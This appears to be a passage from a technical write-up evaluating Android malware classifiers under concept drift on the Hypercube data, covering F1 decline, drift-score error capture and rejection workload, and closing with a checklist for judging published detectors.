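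| Classifier and score | F1 | E-AURC | Errors in the top 400 | F1 change with rejection, points | F1 lost per month, points | Apps withheld per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 0.435 | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.93 | 365 |
| RAMDA | 0.415 | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | 0.89 | 384 |
| Hierarchical, pseudo-loss | 0.391 | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 1.04 | 570 |
| Hierarchical, softmax | 0.391 | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 1.04 | 352 |
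| DeepDrebin | 0.385 | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 1.23 | 333 |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 0.384 | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 1.33 | 397 |
| DeepDrebin, inductive | 0.377 | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | 1.23 | 392 |
| CADE, distance | 0.383 | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.81 | 462 |
| CADE, softmax | 0.383 | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.81 | 993 |
| TIF | 0.383 | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | 1.20 | 316 |
| Random forest | 0.378 | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | 0.82 | 396 |
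| Drebin's SVM, cross-conformal | 0.322 | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | 1.33 | 352 |
| Drebin's SVM, inductive | 0.315 | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | 1.34 | 350 |
| Drebin's SVM | 0.304 | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | 1.32 | 351 |
| MalCertain | 0.297 | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | 1.33 | 325 |
| SecSVM | 0.268 | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | 1.61 | 333 |

Every method lost 0.81 to 1.61 F1 points a month despite monthly retraining. At those rates, the total loss over the 30 months would be between 23 and 47 points. F1 declined in all five runs of every method.

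DRMD's average F1 rose with the number of labels per month, but the gain per added label shrank. It was 0.331 with 50 labels a month, 0.360 with 100, 0.402 with 200 and 0.435 with 400. These differences are approximate because the runs with smaller budgets were separate from the main one.

DRMD was the best classifier, with the highest F1, but DeepDrebin produced the best drift scores, with the lowest excess area. DeepDrebin is a plain neural network that needs only "malware" or "benign" as a label, yet it ranked its errors better than the systems designed for drift.

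Error capture ranged from 17% to 31%, compared with 12% for a random choice. In a month with 3,400 arrivals and an error rate of 8.1%, the classifier makes 275 errors. With the best score, the experts see about 84 of these errors and do not see the other 191. They see 47 with the worst score and 32 with a random choice.

CADE's own score did worst on excess area because many misclassified apps had low drift scores. Herzog and colleagues found that such apps often lie near the centre of a class, where CADE's drift scores are low. When only the apps with the lowest scores were kept, the error rate stayed above the overall 8.1% until about 35% of all apps were included. DRMD had a milder form of the same problem. Of its most confident 1% of predictions, 13% were wrong, though this fell to 5.5% for the top 10%.

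For thirteen of the sixteen combinations, the scores also tended to get worse over the 30 months, as measured by the chance that a misclassified app outranks a correctly classified one, which He and colleagues also used. For the pseudo-loss, this chance dropped from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six. For softmax confidence on the same predictions, it stayed about level, at 0.64 and 0.65.

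### Rejection and workload

Withholding the most doubtful predictions lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen combinations, even though every score found errors more often than chance. This happened because withholding correct "malware" predictions reduces F1, while withholding correct "benign" predictions leaves it unchanged.

Take the month with 275 errors again, and suppose they consist of 200 missed malicious apps and 75 false alarms, while the classifier correctly finds 140 malicious apps. Its F1 is 0.50. Two scores each withhold 400 apps, including 80 of the errors:

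- The first withholds 70 correct detections, 30 false alarms, 50 missed malicious apps and 250 benign apps. F1 on the rest falls to 0.42.
- The second withholds only apps that the classifier labelled benign, 80 of them malicious. F1 on the rest rises to 0.59.

If an analyst then labels all 400 apps correctly, F1 for the whole month is 0.66 with the first score and 0.69 with the second, both well above 0.50. The negative figures in the table are therefore a warning for an operator who relies on the accepted predictions alone, but they do not show that expert review is useless. Herzog and colleagues likewise caution that F1 on the accepted set does not measure detection after review.

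Rejection also missed its workload target of 400 withheld apps a month. Although the system recalculated the cut-off every month, the average ranged from 316 to 993 depending on the method, and the middle-ranked methods missed the target by about 150 apps in a typical month. CADE's distance score averaged 462, close to the target, but in a typical month it missed by around 830 apps.

A detector can also appear to succeed because it withholds many apps. With a cut-off fixed in 2022, rejection by pseudo-loss raised F1 on the accepted apps by 14.6 points, the largest gain of any method, but it withheld 1,159 apps a month, or 38% of the stream. With the monthly cut-off, it withheld 570 apps a month and the gain fell to 4.1 points.

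### How far the AURORA results reach

The steep decline is specific to Hypercube. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older collections. The table shows results for DeepDrebin with 400 labels a month. The training procedures differ a little, so small gaps between rows are not meaningful.

| Collection | Test months | F1 | F1 change per month, points | Errors in the top 400 | Random choice | F1 change with rejection, points |
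|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 2013–2018 | 0.928 | +0.08 | 71% | 12% | +3.3 |
| Transcendent | 2015–2018 | 0.899 | 0.00 | 61% | 15% | +4.5 |
| AndroZoo | 2020–2021 | 0.697 | +1.87 | 64% | 37% | +11.0 |
| Hypercube | 2022–2024 | 0.385 | −1.23 | 30% | 12% | −7.4 |

On the older collections, monthly retraining was enough to keep F1 level or improve it, and a simple drift score found most of the errors. Nobody has established why Hypercube is so much harder. Its apps are newer, and its low antivirus cut-off lets in malware that the other collections leave out. Labels that rest on two engines are also the least certain, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Operators can check whether their own data is closer to Hypercube or to the older collections by running the feature-stability count that Minnei and colleagues use. The count needs labelled data from successive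 periods but no trained detector.

A drift score can get worse even when F1 does not. On the AndroZoo apps with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, while the chance that an error had a higher drift score than a correct prediction fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Someone tracking only F1 would not notice that analysts were getting the wrong apps to label.

All the classifiers used Drebin's features, so the results may not carry over to detectors based on an app's runtime behavior, or to Windows files. The replay also assumes that every label is correct and arrives immediately. The study had no baseline that labeled randomly chosen samples, so it is unclear how much the choice of samples to label contributed to the results.

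Several methods ran in a changed form. The hierarchical classifier was trained without the family names its loss function was designed to use, and the samples to label were chosen by softmax confidence instead of the pseudo-loss. DRMD ran without its option to reject an app. Transcendent used the label-free cut-off instead of its own threshold search. The pseudo-loss's low error capture on Hypercube is therefore weak evidence against the full method of Chen and colleagues, who tested it on other data and judged it by how much its labels improved later models.

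### A checklist for published detectors

These questions help in judging a published result, roughly in order of how much the answer can change the score:

1. Did every training sample exist before every test sample? Check which date the researchers used, and whether they chose settings on data from before the test period. SecSVM's first tuning for *AURORA* used the test months, and Herzog and colleagues had to repeat it without them.
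2. Do malware and benign software come from the same source and the same months?
3. What share of the test data is malicious or drifting? If it is far above the share in your own stream, recalculate precision from recall and the false alarm rate.
4. Which antivirus cut-off defines malware, and what happened to the samples that fell between the two classes?
5. Does the paper show scores month by month and for more than one starting year? A single average can hide a steady decline.
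6. How many labels did experts provide, and how many predictions did the system withhold? An F1 that covers only accepted predictions needs the second number beside it.
7. What counted as a correct flag: a new family, a misclassified sample, or a sample that improved the next model?
8. Did the detector beat the classifier's own confidence and a random choice, with the same number of labels?
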